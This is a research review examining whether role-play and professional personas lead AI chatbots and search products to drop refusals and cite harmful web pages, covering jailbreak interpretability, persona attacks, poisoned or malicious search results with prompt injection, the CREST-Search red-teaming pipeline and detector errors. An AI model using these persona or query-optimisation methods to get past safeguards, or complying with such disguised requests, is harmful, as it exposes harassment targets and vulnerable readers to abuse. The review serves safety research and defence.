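A method called LOCA compares a plain request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version that it answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's activations down into many concepts that people can try to interpret. LOCA searches for the concept and token where copying the value from the plain request into the jailbroken one should bring the model's next word closest to its original refusal. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats the search. On Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes restored refusal on average,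 whereas two earlier methods usually failed even after 20. The researchers mostly judged refusal by the first token of the answer, which is a quick but imperfect test.

Kumar and Ahuja examined in detail one prompt that put Llama into a fictional "Developer Mode" and asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at a middle layer were enough to restore refusal: strengthening a concept associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with harmless programming questions. They conclude that the jailbreak had caused the model to misrecognize the request as partly ordinary coding.

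The results were harder to interpret at an earlier layer. Getting the model to refuse took five changes there, and the last one strengthened a concept linked to harmless questions, the opposite of what one would expect. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that concept. They also cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that in 90% of successful jailbreaks, the model represented the request as harmful and still answered, so "Developer Mode" may be an exception.

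Role-play prompts are hard to classify partly because they combine several elements. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) separates persona, scenario and closing instructions, and each could affect the model differently. For instance, a scenario might disguise the harm, while a closing instruction to stay in character might suppress the refusal.

### Why a professional pretext is different

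An assigned persona changes the role the model takes on, while a user's claimed role or stated purpose changes the model's view of who is asking and why. *HarmThoughts* (2026), which classifies the reasoning that models write out before answering, treats these as separate routes to compliance. In the first, the model adopts an identity that distances it from its safety training. In the second, it justifies helping by taking a charitable view of the user.

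Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, studied charitable interpretation in Llama 2 13B. They gave the model harmful requests that another model had reworded to sound less blatant, and it answered 39% of them. When they subtracted a direction representing a selfish user from the model's activations, the rate rose to 52%. The model's representation of the user caused it to misrecognize the requests. When they transferred the altered activations into a new prompt about the user's motives, the model gave innocent ones, describing a request for misinformation, for example, as an attempt to create a thought experiment.

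Describing the user to the model was much less effective. The researchers placed about 100 self-descriptions before each request, and of the favourable personas, only "curious" made the model significantly more likely to answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model discounts users' favourable descriptions of themselves. The descriptions also tended to make the model refuse harmless requests more often, much as legal claims did in the study by Kucherenko and colleagues.

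Information that isn't offered as a justification may be more effective. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that giving Qwen3-8B access to personal memories about a user moved its activations for harmful requests towards those for benign ones.

For personas in general, the evidence moderately favours the explanation that they suppress refusal. Zhong and Li show that such suppression can happen, and both Llama models still register harm when they comply with template jailbreaks. The Qwen2 results and the "Developer Mode" case suggest instead that the model fails to recognise the harm. Competing objectives could plausibly explain why training leaves models open to either failure.

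A professional pretext can get a model to comply just by making a harmful request look harmless. In the harassment case, the user asks for exhibits to support a legal claim, and every part of the prompt is consistent with that purpose. If the model classifies the request as harmless, no refusal signal arises for a persona to suppress, and the model can comply without leaving its default character.

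The name is slightly unfair here, though, because the same reading would be correct if the prompt came from a genuine lawyer.

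## How does a harmful page end up cited as evidence?

After a model agrees to help, a harmful page must still pass through five stages before it reaches the user as evidence: rewriting the request, ranking the pages, reading them, writing the answer and choosing citations. Most studies measure only one or two of these stages.

### Rewriting the request

Outsiders usually can't see the queries a model sends, but they can compare the sources it returns. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search products, Google and Bing. Both kinds of engine returned 38% of all the web domains that appeared, while only the AI products returned another 37%. Even Google's ordinary search, its AI Mode and Gemini differed substantially in the domains they returned.

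Zhang, Ye and colleagues think harmful pages end up cited because the AI products break a question into smaller queries instead of searching for the user's full wording. They didn't observe those queries, so this is a guess, although it fits Google's description of how Gemini searches.

A professional framing could matter even when the model would have answered the plain request, if wording affects which pages the search returns. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of wording, though not of professions. They began with about 24,000 web addresses that three threat databases listed as malicious, discarded the dead ones, checked the rest by hand and drew a random sample of 100. For each site, GPT-4o produced two queries that didn't ask for anything malicious: five keywords extracted from the site, such as "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode", and a question based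 on those keywords that an ordinary person might type.

The researchers then submitted both versions to seven commercial products and looked for malicious links. Wording clearly mattered for some products, but neither version was safer for all of them. ChatGPT Search returned no malicious links for 39 of the 100 keyword lists and 60 of the 100 questions, while Kimi, a Chinese assistant, returned none for 54 of the lists and 40 of the questions. Across all seven products, the share of results without malicious links rose only from 52% for the lists to 56% for the questions. The number of answers that cited a malicious site without a warning was nearly the same, at 169 of 700 for the lists and 165 of 700 for the questions.

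Luo and colleagues also noticed that Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao refused searches containing certain words, such as "gambling", but answered when the same words appeared in a question asking for reliable information. This is the closest their study comes to testing a respectable framing, but they made the observation in passing, without a count, and it concerns refusal more than the choice of search terms. The refusals may also explain part of Kimi's result, since a refusal contains no links and would presumably count as clean.

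### Ranking

A malicious site is an unusually good match for keywords taken from its own pages, so these tests can't show how often ordinary searches lead to malicious sites. The security company Netcraft used more typical queries, about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, it reports malicious links in 1.7% of what ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity returned across 2,905 responses. Low-quality pages are more common. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites.

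A product that retrieves more pages may also retrieve more harmful ones. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Grok retrieved an average of 3.60 malicious links per keyword list and ChatGPT Search 3.04, compared with about two or fewer for the other products. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because Grok and ChatGPT Search retrieved many pages in total.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that the sites AI products choose tend to be more structured and easier to read than those Google and Bing return, with more links to reputable sources and fewer visitors. These are correlations, so copying the features might not make a site more likely to be chosen. But an attacker can easily copy most of them, and doesn't need an established audience. Help Net Security's *You can't trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* describes attackers who already design pages for chatbots, with correct documentation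 and the look of a support site.

It is unclear whether AI search is more dangerous than ordinary search. Luo and colleagues compared 2,875 links and found the AI products safer, whereas Zhang, Ye and colleagues found no advantage even though the AI products returned fewer sources. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Luo and colleagues write in their conference slides that the AI products are "now safer" than traditional search after the team contacted the companies about the problem.

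All of this concerns sites that attack their visitors or are low-quality. The forum thread in the harassment example can rank well without an attacker promoting it, simply because it contains the words the model searched for.

### Reading the page

A model can fail to detect that a page in its search results is harmful. Luo and colleagues tested this on Perplexity, using each of the eight underlying models it offered. They invented a cryptocurrency trading platform and published documentation for it, including sample code that would send a programmer's secret key to the supposed attacker. With all eight models, Perplexity reproduced the code and explained where to insert the key.

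In a second test, the researchers built a website for another invented subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation of it. They presented the imitation as the official site and included a warning to readers against the original. To trace where an answer came from, they reversed some of the facts, so that an imaginary species was of "least concern" on one site and "critically endangered" on the other. All eight models treated the imitation as authentic and attached warnings to the original. Only two used any content from the original.

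Both subjects were fictional, so the models had no independent source to check. SafeSearch, which Dong and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, also gives models genuine pages to consult. It contains 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: harmful output, biased content, hidden advertising, misinformation, and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions meant for the model. In each case, an innocent user asks an ordinary question. The search tool returns five genuine pages, and the researchers add an unreliable one, written by GPT-4.1-mini to push the answer towards a specific bad outcome. A judge model then checks whether that outcome appears in the answer. Its verdicts agreed with human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

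The researchers tried 17 models in up to three designs. In the simplest, a search workflow, the system searches for the user's exact words and hands the results to the model. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and can search again. A deep-research system carries out a longer investigation. These are the failure rates for some of the models in the first two designs:

| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling |
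|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| o4-mini | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 63.1% | 49.3% |

The deep-research average was 38.9%, but it covers only five models, so comparing the same model across designs is more informative. With deep research, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell to 57.4%, Qwen3-8B's to 45.8% and DeepSeek-R1's to 30.6%. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to further searches, which let the model compare sources and rely less on any one page. Some of the improvement may come from the test's design, because the unreliable page appeared only in the first search. Failure rates rose when the search tool returned fewer genuine pages.

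These percentages describe what happens once an unreliable page appears in the search results, not how often search goes wrong in everyday use. The researchers kept only test cases that Qwen3-8B failed with the unreliable page present and passed without it. The rates also cover models that have since had successors, and the gap between GPT-4.1 (85.0% in the search workflow) and GPT-5 suggests that the figures can change quickly.

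A user would have trouble spotting the failures, because adding the unreliable page barely lowered the answers' helpfulness scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, an automated rater gave the search-workflow answers an average of 91.9 with genuine results and 91.4 with the unreliable page added.

SafeSearch tests how models handle unreliable search results when the user is innocent. A model that does well on it may do no better than others when a user hides their intent behind a profession. The unreliable pages in SafeSearch mislead the model, so a careful model has a reason to discount them. The forum thread doesn't mislead the model, because it contains the real abuse that the supposed lawyer asked for. Comparing it with other sources would only confirm that it is relevant.

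### Writing the answer

Retrieved pages can also weaken a model's safeguards without containing anything harmful. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, studied this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with no disguise or persona. Their main comparison was between answers the models gave from memory and answers they gave after receiving the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those documents. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

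Eight of the eleven models gave far more unsafe answers when given documents. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. An and colleagues had two models check whether the Wikipedia paragraphs had supplied the harmful information. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question.

Safe documents produced most of the increase in unsafe answers. When all five paragraphs were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and these made up 81.8% of the unsafe answers it gave with documents. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Unsafe documents raised the rates much more, to 31.5% for Llama-3-8B, 38.3% for GPT-4o and 6.8% for Claude.

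An and colleagues saw two patterns in the answers they examined. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In others, the model ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from memory, which it would have withheld if it hadn't been given the documents. The researchers suspect that relevant documents make a topic look acceptable, and that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training to trigger the usual refusal.

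The models received new text and new instructions at the same time, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects. The request to summarise might have made the models less cautious whatever the text contained. A version that also let them use their own knowledge gave nearly the same results, which rules out the strict "only these documents" wording as the main cause. A single paragraph of text was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more paragraphs generally made unsafe answers more likely.

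Gemma 7B appeared to be an exception because it stayed about as safe with documents as without them. But it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, so An and colleagues conclude that it was simply bad at finding information in documents.

Search results can therefore affect whether a model refuses a disguised request. A model that would refuse a question without search results may answer it after reading five relevant pages, even if those pages are reputable. In the harassment example, the news reports and the court judgment might make the model more willing to engage with the thread that appears alongside them. However, An and colleagues measured harmful text and didn't test whether models also become more willing to link to harmful pages.

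Retrieval can also make a jailbreak fail. An and colleagues used two automated methods to find text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when it had no retrieved documents. Most of these prompts stopped working once the model received documents. The persona experiments with GPT-4o and similar models also measured refusals without retrieved documents, so their results may not carry over to search either. A persona in plain English is probably less likely to stop working than machine-optimised text, and the method that produced readable prompts carried over to retrieval slightly better than the one that produced gibberish.

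### Citing the page

A model that has read a harmful page can still leave it out of the answer. The number of harmful links an answer contains therefore depends on two quantities:

harmful links cited = harmful pages retrieved × share of those pages cited

ChatGPT Search retrieved the most malicious links in response to keyword lists, at 3.04 per list, but cited only 13.2% of them, or about 0.4 per answer. Perplexity Pro retrieved fewer but cited 70.7% of them. Doubao cited a similar share, 67.6%, but most of its citations came with a warning.

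In the conference version of their study, Luo and colleagues report that 47% of responses contained a malicious link somewhere and that 34% cited one in the answer itself. An earlier version gives the results for each product, grading every response by its worst link. These are the results for the 100 keyword lists:

| Product | Cited without a warning | Cited with a warning | Only in the source list | No malicious link |
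|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 9 | 40 | 39 |
| Copilot | 14 | 12 | no source list | 74 |
| Doubao | 10 | 21 | 10 | 59 |
| Grok | 41 | 7 | 21 | 31 |
| Kimi | 32 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 9 | 8 | 57 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 6 | 11 | 49 |

About 24% of these responses cited a malicious site without a warning, and another 10% cited one with a warning, so the headline figure of 34% seems to include both. The difference matters to someone trying to avoid a phishing site, because "warning" can mean that the answer also points to the legitimate site. But a warning only confirms the link for someone who wants the harmful page.

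A link that appears only in the source list can also appear in a later answer. Luo and colleagues asked the products directly about such links. Of 53 links from ChatGPT Search, 34 then appeared in the answer, 16 of them with a warning. Grok could open 49 of its links and cited 48. A user who poses as a professional could do the same by asking an ordinary follow-up question about one of the sources.

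These product figures are from late 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date. Grok had returned 25 links for every query, but in the later study by Zhang, Ye and colleagues it cited no website in 82% of its responses.

### Trust in the citation

Models put a lot of trust in the text they retrieve. Dong and colleagues read failed answers and found that the usual cause was uncritical trust in the search results. Luo and colleagues succeeded with an imitation site partly by labelling it official. This resembles the finding that models accept wrong answers more readily when the stated source sounds authoritative. But models don't always follow what they read. When Dong and colleagues asked 1,000 health questions with and without search, search changed the yes-or-no answer in only 46 cases. Many of those changes were towards accepting risky or unproven treatments.

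Readers appear to trust citations as well. Zhang, Ye and colleagues review earlier experiments in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers. In one, the number and type of citations strongly influenced users even when the citations were incorrect. In others, people who used AI search overlooked errors or relied too heavily on wrong answers. These experiments concern factual mistakes, so they don't show how readers respond to a link that leads to abuse.

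The person who disguised the request already wants the page, so they don't need to trust the citation. The citation's authority matters more to other readers, such as a colleague who receives the answer as a legal memo and opens the exhibits without expecting abusive content. Checking whether the citation is accurate wouldn't protect that colleague, because the cited thread does contain the abuse described in the answer.

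### Whether a persona changes the sources

None of these studies varied the user's or the model's role and then recorded which queries the model sent or which sources it chose. Zhang, Ye and colleagues browsed in incognito mode and turned off ChatGPT's memory to keep information about the user out of their results. Luo and colleagues changed the form of a query but not who was asking. Dong and colleagues inserted the same unreliable page whatever the model searched for, and An and colleagues retrieved documents using the question exactly as written. *When Search Goes Wrong* tests the final outcome, whether harmless-looking queries lead models to unsafe citations.

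The argument that professional framing leads to harmful citations assumes that the role carries over into the model's search queries, which the existing studies don't establish. They do show that a change of wording can alter the links a product returns, and that models often use harmful pages once they have them. But the model may drop the legal role when it writes its own queries, in which case the role has no effect on which pages come back.

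## Has anyone shown that professional framing causes harmful citations?

No one appears to have shown this. The closest attempt seems to be CREST-Search, in which Chen and colleagues sent role-play queries to commercial search models and checked the pages those models cited. Most of the queries led to something an automated detector flagged as harmful. But Chen and colleagues didn't run the same queries without the role, so nobody knows how many would have had the same result anyway.

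### How CREST-Search works

In the first of the study's two stages, Chen and colleagues assembled WebSearch-Harm, a collection of queries that led to harmful citations. Experts wrote a few examples by hand, and a language model wrote many more, each aimed at one category of harm and using one strategy. The search version of GPT-4o ran the queries while moderation tools checked the pages it cited. If the tools found nothing harmful, another model revised the query and the search model tried again, for at most ten rounds. Chen and colleagues dropped duplicates and queries that never worked, then added more of the kinds that were scarce.

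The finished collection has 1,431 queries. Chen and colleagues used it to fine-tune Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (train it further on a narrower task). The fine-tuned model could then write similar queries without the trial and error.

In the second stage, this model wrote 100 queries for each combination of three strategies and five categories of harm, 1,500 in total. Chen and colleagues ran each query three times on the search versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set no system prompt, so any role had to come from the user's message, as it would for most people using a finished product.

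Their main measure is the risk detection rate, the share of queries for which at least one of two automated detectors flags the answer or a page it cites. These are the rates for each strategy:

| Category | Role play | Keyword injection | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 79.3% | 87.1% | 73.5% |
| Hate | 76.1% | 76.5% | 73.2% |
| Self-harm | 81.3% | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| Sexual content | 86.1% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
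| Violence | 80.6% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| Average | 80.8% | 81.6% | 78.9% |

Citation risks made up 89.3% of all the risks detected. In 74.7% of detected cases, the cited page was the only problem. Since the detection rate was 80.5%, about 60% of all queries must have produced a harmless-looking answer that cited a flagged page, which a safety test that checks only the answer would miss.

The Gemini models had higher rates than the GPT models on average. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because Gemini uses Google Search, which is good at finding things, including harmful ones. That fits with *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which attributes 88–96% of the variation in citation quality to the search provider rather than the language model. The training queries had all succeeded against GPT-4o, so the high rates on Gemini also suggest that the method doesn't just exploit a quirk of that model.

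The study is good evidence that queries can get past the safeguards of several commercial models and return pages that a moderation tool flags, but it is much weaker evidence of why this happens.

### What did the role add?

In CREST-Search, keyword injection did about as well as role play without needing a role, so a role is unnecessary for this kind of attack. A role might still help compared with a plain query, but CREST-Search includes no plain queries for comparison. Each strategy also had its own set of queries, which could differ in topic, length and vocabulary as well as in whether they assigned a role.

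The small differences between the strategies could easily be chance. Each average rests on 500 queries. If the queries are independent and about 80% of them succeed, the standard error of the difference between two strategies is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.025

This is 2.5 percentage points, so a difference would normally need to be about five points to be meaningful. Role play is 0.8 points behind keyword injection and 1.9 points ahead of exaggeration. Averaging over repeated runs and several models might shrink the error a little, but one model wrote all 1,500 queries, so many are probably similar, and 500 similar queries provide less information than 500 independent ones.

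Each category has only 100 queries per strategy, so the standard error within a category rises to between five and six points. The largest gap in the table is in harassment, where keyword injection scored 13.6 points higher than exaggeration. That gap would be significant if it were the only comparison, but the table allows fifteen such comparisons, so one gap of about that size isn't very surprising.

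Chen and colleagues also write that their fine-tuned model's queries did not trigger refusals. If that holds for all three strategies, keyword injection and exaggeration got past the models' safeguards without a role. The persona experiments without web search found that a role can prevent refusals, but the published rates don't show whether the role-play queries here would have been refused without one.

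Search can weaken refusals even when the prompt assigns no role. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found in *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents* that search agents produced harmful outputs more often than the same kind of model without search. In their example, a user asks how to track someone's location without consent. The base model refuses, while an agent instructed to retrieve and cite sources may search for documents. An experimenter who added a role to that question and got a harmful answer might wrongly attribute the answer to the role.

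Optimisation had a much larger effect than the choice of strategy. Chen and colleagues gave the same categories and strategies to a general model with no special training, and its queries had a detection rate of 31.1%. The rate rose to 49.3% with a few successful queries as examples, and to 80.5% with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned rate was 49 points above that of the untrained model, while the strategies differed by at most 2.7 points. Allowing more rounds of refinement also raised the rate, which for harassment went from 34.6% with one round to 73.8% with ten.

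The untrained model is closer to what an ordinary person might achieve by typing "act as a legal adviser", although even that model had instructions to find harmful pages. Its 31.1% is an average over all three strategies, so role play alone could have done better or worse. The fine-tuned model may have learned to write more convincing roles, or it may have learned which topics and search terms tend to bring up harmful pages, in which case the roles could have had little effect.

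Chen and colleagues suggest, based on the make-up of their training data, that role-based scenarios are particularly effective for producing diverse queries that bypass safeguards. Role play accounts for 556 of the 1,431 queries, ahead of keyword injection (514) and exaggeration (361). But Chen and colleagues had added queries to balance the collection, and these counts of successful queries mean little without the number of attempts. The final tests don't support their interpretation either, since role play came second despite having the most training examples. Among the role-play queries, sexual content had the fewest examples (86) and the highest detection rate (86.1%).

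The comparison with earlier attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the role either. Chen and colleagues compared CREST-Search with four existing sets of prompts, and the best of these, HarmBench, reached only 11.6%, compared with 80.5% for CREST-Search. The existing prompts were written to get harmful text out of models without web access. Many of them ask openly for something harmful, so a model can refuse them and cite nothing. The gap shows that tests for ordinary chatbots are bad at finding citation risks. Measuring the effect of a disguise would require comparing it with an undisguised search for the same pages.

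### How harmless were the queries?

Chen and colleagues describe their queries as seemingly benign, but at least one of the three detectors they used to check this labelled 23.6% of the queries toxic. The figures for earlier prompt sets were more than twice as high, ranging from 49.9% to 87.9%.

As the queries became more successful, they also became more toxic. Toxicity was 7.7% for the untrained model, 12.2% for the model with examples and 23.6% after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues say that the untrained model's queries look cleaner largely because most of them fail to trigger any risk. Another possibility is that fine-tuning taught the model to ask for harmful material a bit more openly. If so, some of the improvement came from weakening the disguise that a role is supposed to provide.

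The other 76.4% may include harmful queries that the detectors labeled benign. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined the mistakes of a different safety classifier and found that its main genuine misses were jailbreaks and role-play prompts that hid a harmful request in an elaborate story. The detectors in CREST-Search might share this weakness, so they could label a role-play query benign even though a person would immediately recognize its harmful purpose.

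### What the detectors count as harm

CREST-Search counts a query as successful if either of its two detectors flags the answer or any page the answer cites. This rule makes false alarms likely, because the model may cite several pages and either detector could wrongly flag any of them.

One detector is a version of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta. For the risk detection rate, Chen and colleagues cite *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024), which describes a classifier compressed to 440 megabytes so that it could run on a phone. This classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of safe English items in Meta's internal test, compared with 4.0% for the much larger 8B version, which Fedorov and colleagues recommend when developers have the resources to run it. They trained the small classifier on conversations between people and AI systems, so its error rate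 on web pages could be quite different.

To see how errors add up, suppose that the rate did carry over and that an answer cited five harmless pages. The chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − (1 − 0.084)⁵ ≈ 0.36

This is only an illustration, since mistakes on related pages are unlikely to be independent. In the study, detectors flagged 31.1% of the untrained model's queries, so false alarms can't have affected more than that share. This limit doesn't apply to the fine-tuned model's queries, because its training data came from a process that stopped revising a query as soon as a detector raised an alarm. Queries that set off false alarms would have been collected along with those that found real abuse.

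OpenAI's moderation service, the other detector, is especially prone to wrongly flagging text about violence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a test on 3,121 Wikipedia pages, which the researchers chose for their neutral, encyclopedic tone. The service flagged 2.4% of them, and violence was the reason in 81.5% of those cases. The flagged text included a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, an account of human rights violations in Turkmenistan and descriptions of police dramas. Pages about criminal justice were among those it flagged most often.

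Some of these alarms would be correct under the definitions in CREST-Search. Its violence category covers content "depicting death, physical assault, severe injury, or other forms of violence", and its self-harm category also includes depictions. A news report about a stabbing could meet the violence definition without encouraging violence. The categories for hate and harassment are narrower because they require content that expresses, incites or promotes the abuse. A detector may still struggle to tell a page that insults people from one that quotes the insult to condemn it.

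Detectors might be especially prone to wrongly flagging legal pages. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested moderation tools on examples from several professional fields. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 62.5% of the safe items in one set from the law domain and 51.2% in another, while OpenAI's newer moderation service wrongly flagged only 2.5% in the first set. Those items may not resemble web pages, so the numbers don't transfer directly. Still, if the model in the harassment case had cited only the court judgment and not the forum thread, it would have avoided citation risk, but a detector might have flagged the judgment for quoting the abuse and counted the attack as a success.

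Detectors also miss harmful material. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items across several benchmarks. So the true rate in CREST-Search could be higher than 80.5%, as well as lower.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how much the choice of detector can matter. They ran eight evaluators on the same outputs from two Llama models and compared 1,040 of their verdicts with one researcher's labels. OpenAI's service agreed least with the researcher, with a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It missed 35 of the 48 answers that the researcher considered harmful and flagged 45 that the researcher did not. Most of its false alarms on one model were refusals, usually of requests about bombs or other weapons.

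Either Llama model could look weaker depending on the evaluator, while the human labels showed little difference between them. Wan and colleagues used only one human annotator and studied answers rather than cited pages. Even so, a gap of one or two points between role play and another strategy could plausibly disappear or reverse with different detectors.

### Who is harmed if the user wants the page?

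Chen and colleagues worry mainly that a user will read a harmless answer, click on a source and find something harmful. This worry makes more sense for a user who didn't expect the page than for one who disguised the request to get it, and who could perhaps have found it with an ordinary search engine. A sceptic could argue that much of what CREST-Search measures is how well a search tool finds what a determined user is looking for.

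Self-harm is the clearest exception. A person in crisis may want a page that encourages self-injury, and wanting it is part of the danger. The role-play queries had a detection rate of 81.3% in this category, but the category also includes pages that only depict self-harm, so the share that would encourage a vulnerable reader to self-harm is unknown.

The victims of harassment and hate are often people who never used the model. In the harassment case, the user wants to find the forum thread and join in, and the target group suffers if the model helps. How much blame the model deserves depends on how much easier it made the search. It may make hardly any difference if the forum is famous, but it could help a lot if the user doesn't know the right search terms, because the model can work them out, read through the results and pick the thread with the worst abuse. CREST-Search doesn't compare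 the model with a person using a normal search engine, so it doesn't show how large this advantage is.

Someone other than the person reading the answer may also have set the role. A company might give its legal research tool the role of legal adviser in the system prompt, and its customers would receive links that reflect a role they never chose. Others may receive the answer second-hand. *Verified Misguidance* argues that users treat a citation as a guarantee of accuracy and that an answer faithful to an unsuitable source gives no visible sign of a problem. The paper is about misleading information, but someone who trusts a link for its accuracy is also likely to open it.

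Finally, ordinary users may send similar queries by accident because they want a lawyer's style of answer. It would matter a great deal if they often received harmful links, but the study doesn't show whether they do. Its queries came from a model trained to find harmful pages, so the 80.5% rate for those queries is very weak evidence of what happens to people who are trying to do their jobs.

These replies show that a citation can do harm even when the person asking wants it. But they apply to very different situations, and the risk detection rate combines them all into one figure. That figure also includes the genuine lawyer, for whom the same link was the right answer.

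### An experiment that would isolate the role

A controlled test would start with a fixed set of search requests that nobody had optimised. Each request would have five versions: the plain request, one that gives the model a neutral role such as a helpful assistant, one that assigns the model a profession, one in which the user claims that profession, and one that gives only a professional purpose. The rest of the request would stay the same.

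*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested whether models admit to being AI while playing a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. Its design is a partial model for an experiment on citations. It included two controls, one with an empty system prompt and one with a standard AI assistant, but it used only one wording for each profession. The neurosurgeon was renowned and had 25 years of experience, while the financial adviser had helped hundreds of clients, so the effect of the job can't be separated from the effect of the biography. An experiment on citations should use several wordings for each role.

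It should also include both requests that the model refuses without the role and requests that it already answers. If the role increases harmful citations only for requests the model would otherwise refuse, it probably works by preventing refusals. An increase for requests the model already answers would mean that the role affects the search or the choice of sources.

Those two effects can be separated by mixing the versions. Let q₀ be the plain request and q₁ the professional one. As before, R(q) is the set of pages found and M(q, D) is the model's answer. The experiment would run all four combinations:

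| | Pages found with the plain request | Pages found with the professional request |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reads the plain request** | M(q₀, R(q₀)) | M(q₀, R(q₁)) |
| **Model reads the professional request** | M(q₁, R(q₀)) | M(q₁, R(q₁)) |

Only the pages change across the top row, so any increase in harmful citations there comes from the search. The pages stay the same down the left column, so any increase there comes from how the model treats them. The bottom right cell represents normal use. If its increase is larger than the other two combined, the role's effects on search and on reading reinforce each other.

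For models that write their own search queries, the researchers would also record those queries and check whether they still mention the profession. They would have to save the search results and use a single search provider throughout, because providers differ so much. Outsiders can't do all of this with a closed product, but they can with a model that accepts documents from a search tool they control. Dong and colleagues inserted unreliable pages into search results in roughly this way.

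People who don't know which version produced a citation should then judge the pages. Their instructions would need to distinguish a page that abuses someone from a page that reports the abuse. Automated detectors could still label most of the pages if the researchers checked them against a sample of these human labels, as Wan and colleagues recommend. Running the detectors on pages from ordinary, harmless searches would show how often they raise false alarms.

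The experiment would need to be larger than CREST-Search to detect a modest effect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 85% takes about 900 queries per version, assuming unrelated queries, the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. Using matched versions of the same request would normally reduce that number. Starting with requests that succeed less often would also help, because the role can add little when the plain version already succeeds 80% of the time.

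Non-exhaustive searches found no replication of CREST-Search on newer models. The four models in the original study now have successors, and Dong and colleagues tested newer models only with innocent users. Repeating CREST-Search unchanged would show whether its queries still lead models to cite harmful websites, but even a high rate would not show whether the professional role causes those citations.

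## Can a model be made to judge the request behind the persona?

Nobody has shown that a professional role causes harmful citations, but a persona can stop some models from refusing. Developers can try to prevent this by adding instructions to the prompt, checking the prompt or the answer, changing the model's activations while it runs, or retraining it. Most of the tests used chatbots without search, and most of the personas were villains, chatbots without rules, or characters selected by an algorithm. A lawyer asking for exhibits is a harder case because the role itself may contain nothing suspicious.

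### Warnings and rewording

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried three defences against the personas they had selected for preventing refusals. One was a warning in the system prompt, telling the model not to adopt a bad persona easily. In another, GPT-4o paraphrased the persona before the target model read it. They also tried a template from earlier research that tells the model to put safety first. These are the resulting refusal rates:

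| Condition | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Persona, warning | 5.0% | 6.9% | 48.5% | 18.8% |
| Persona, paraphrased | 30.2% | 22.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Persona, safety-first template | 18.5% | 26.6% | 16.2% | 11.2% |

None of the defences restored refusals to near their original level. The warning restored about half of GPT-4o's refusals on AdvBench but almost none of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o may be better at following such a warning, but each model was tested with a different persona, which could also explain the gap.

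A paraphrase keeps the persona's meaning, so if it restores a quarter of the refusals, part of the persona's effect must come from its exact wording, which forty rounds of selection had tuned. Paraphrasing would probably achieve less when a user simply types "act as a legal adviser", because that wording hasn't been tuned. It would also be harder to apply. In these tests the persona stood alone in the system prompt, but chat users write the role and the request in one message, and a paraphrase of the whole message would still describe a lawyer who needs exhibits.

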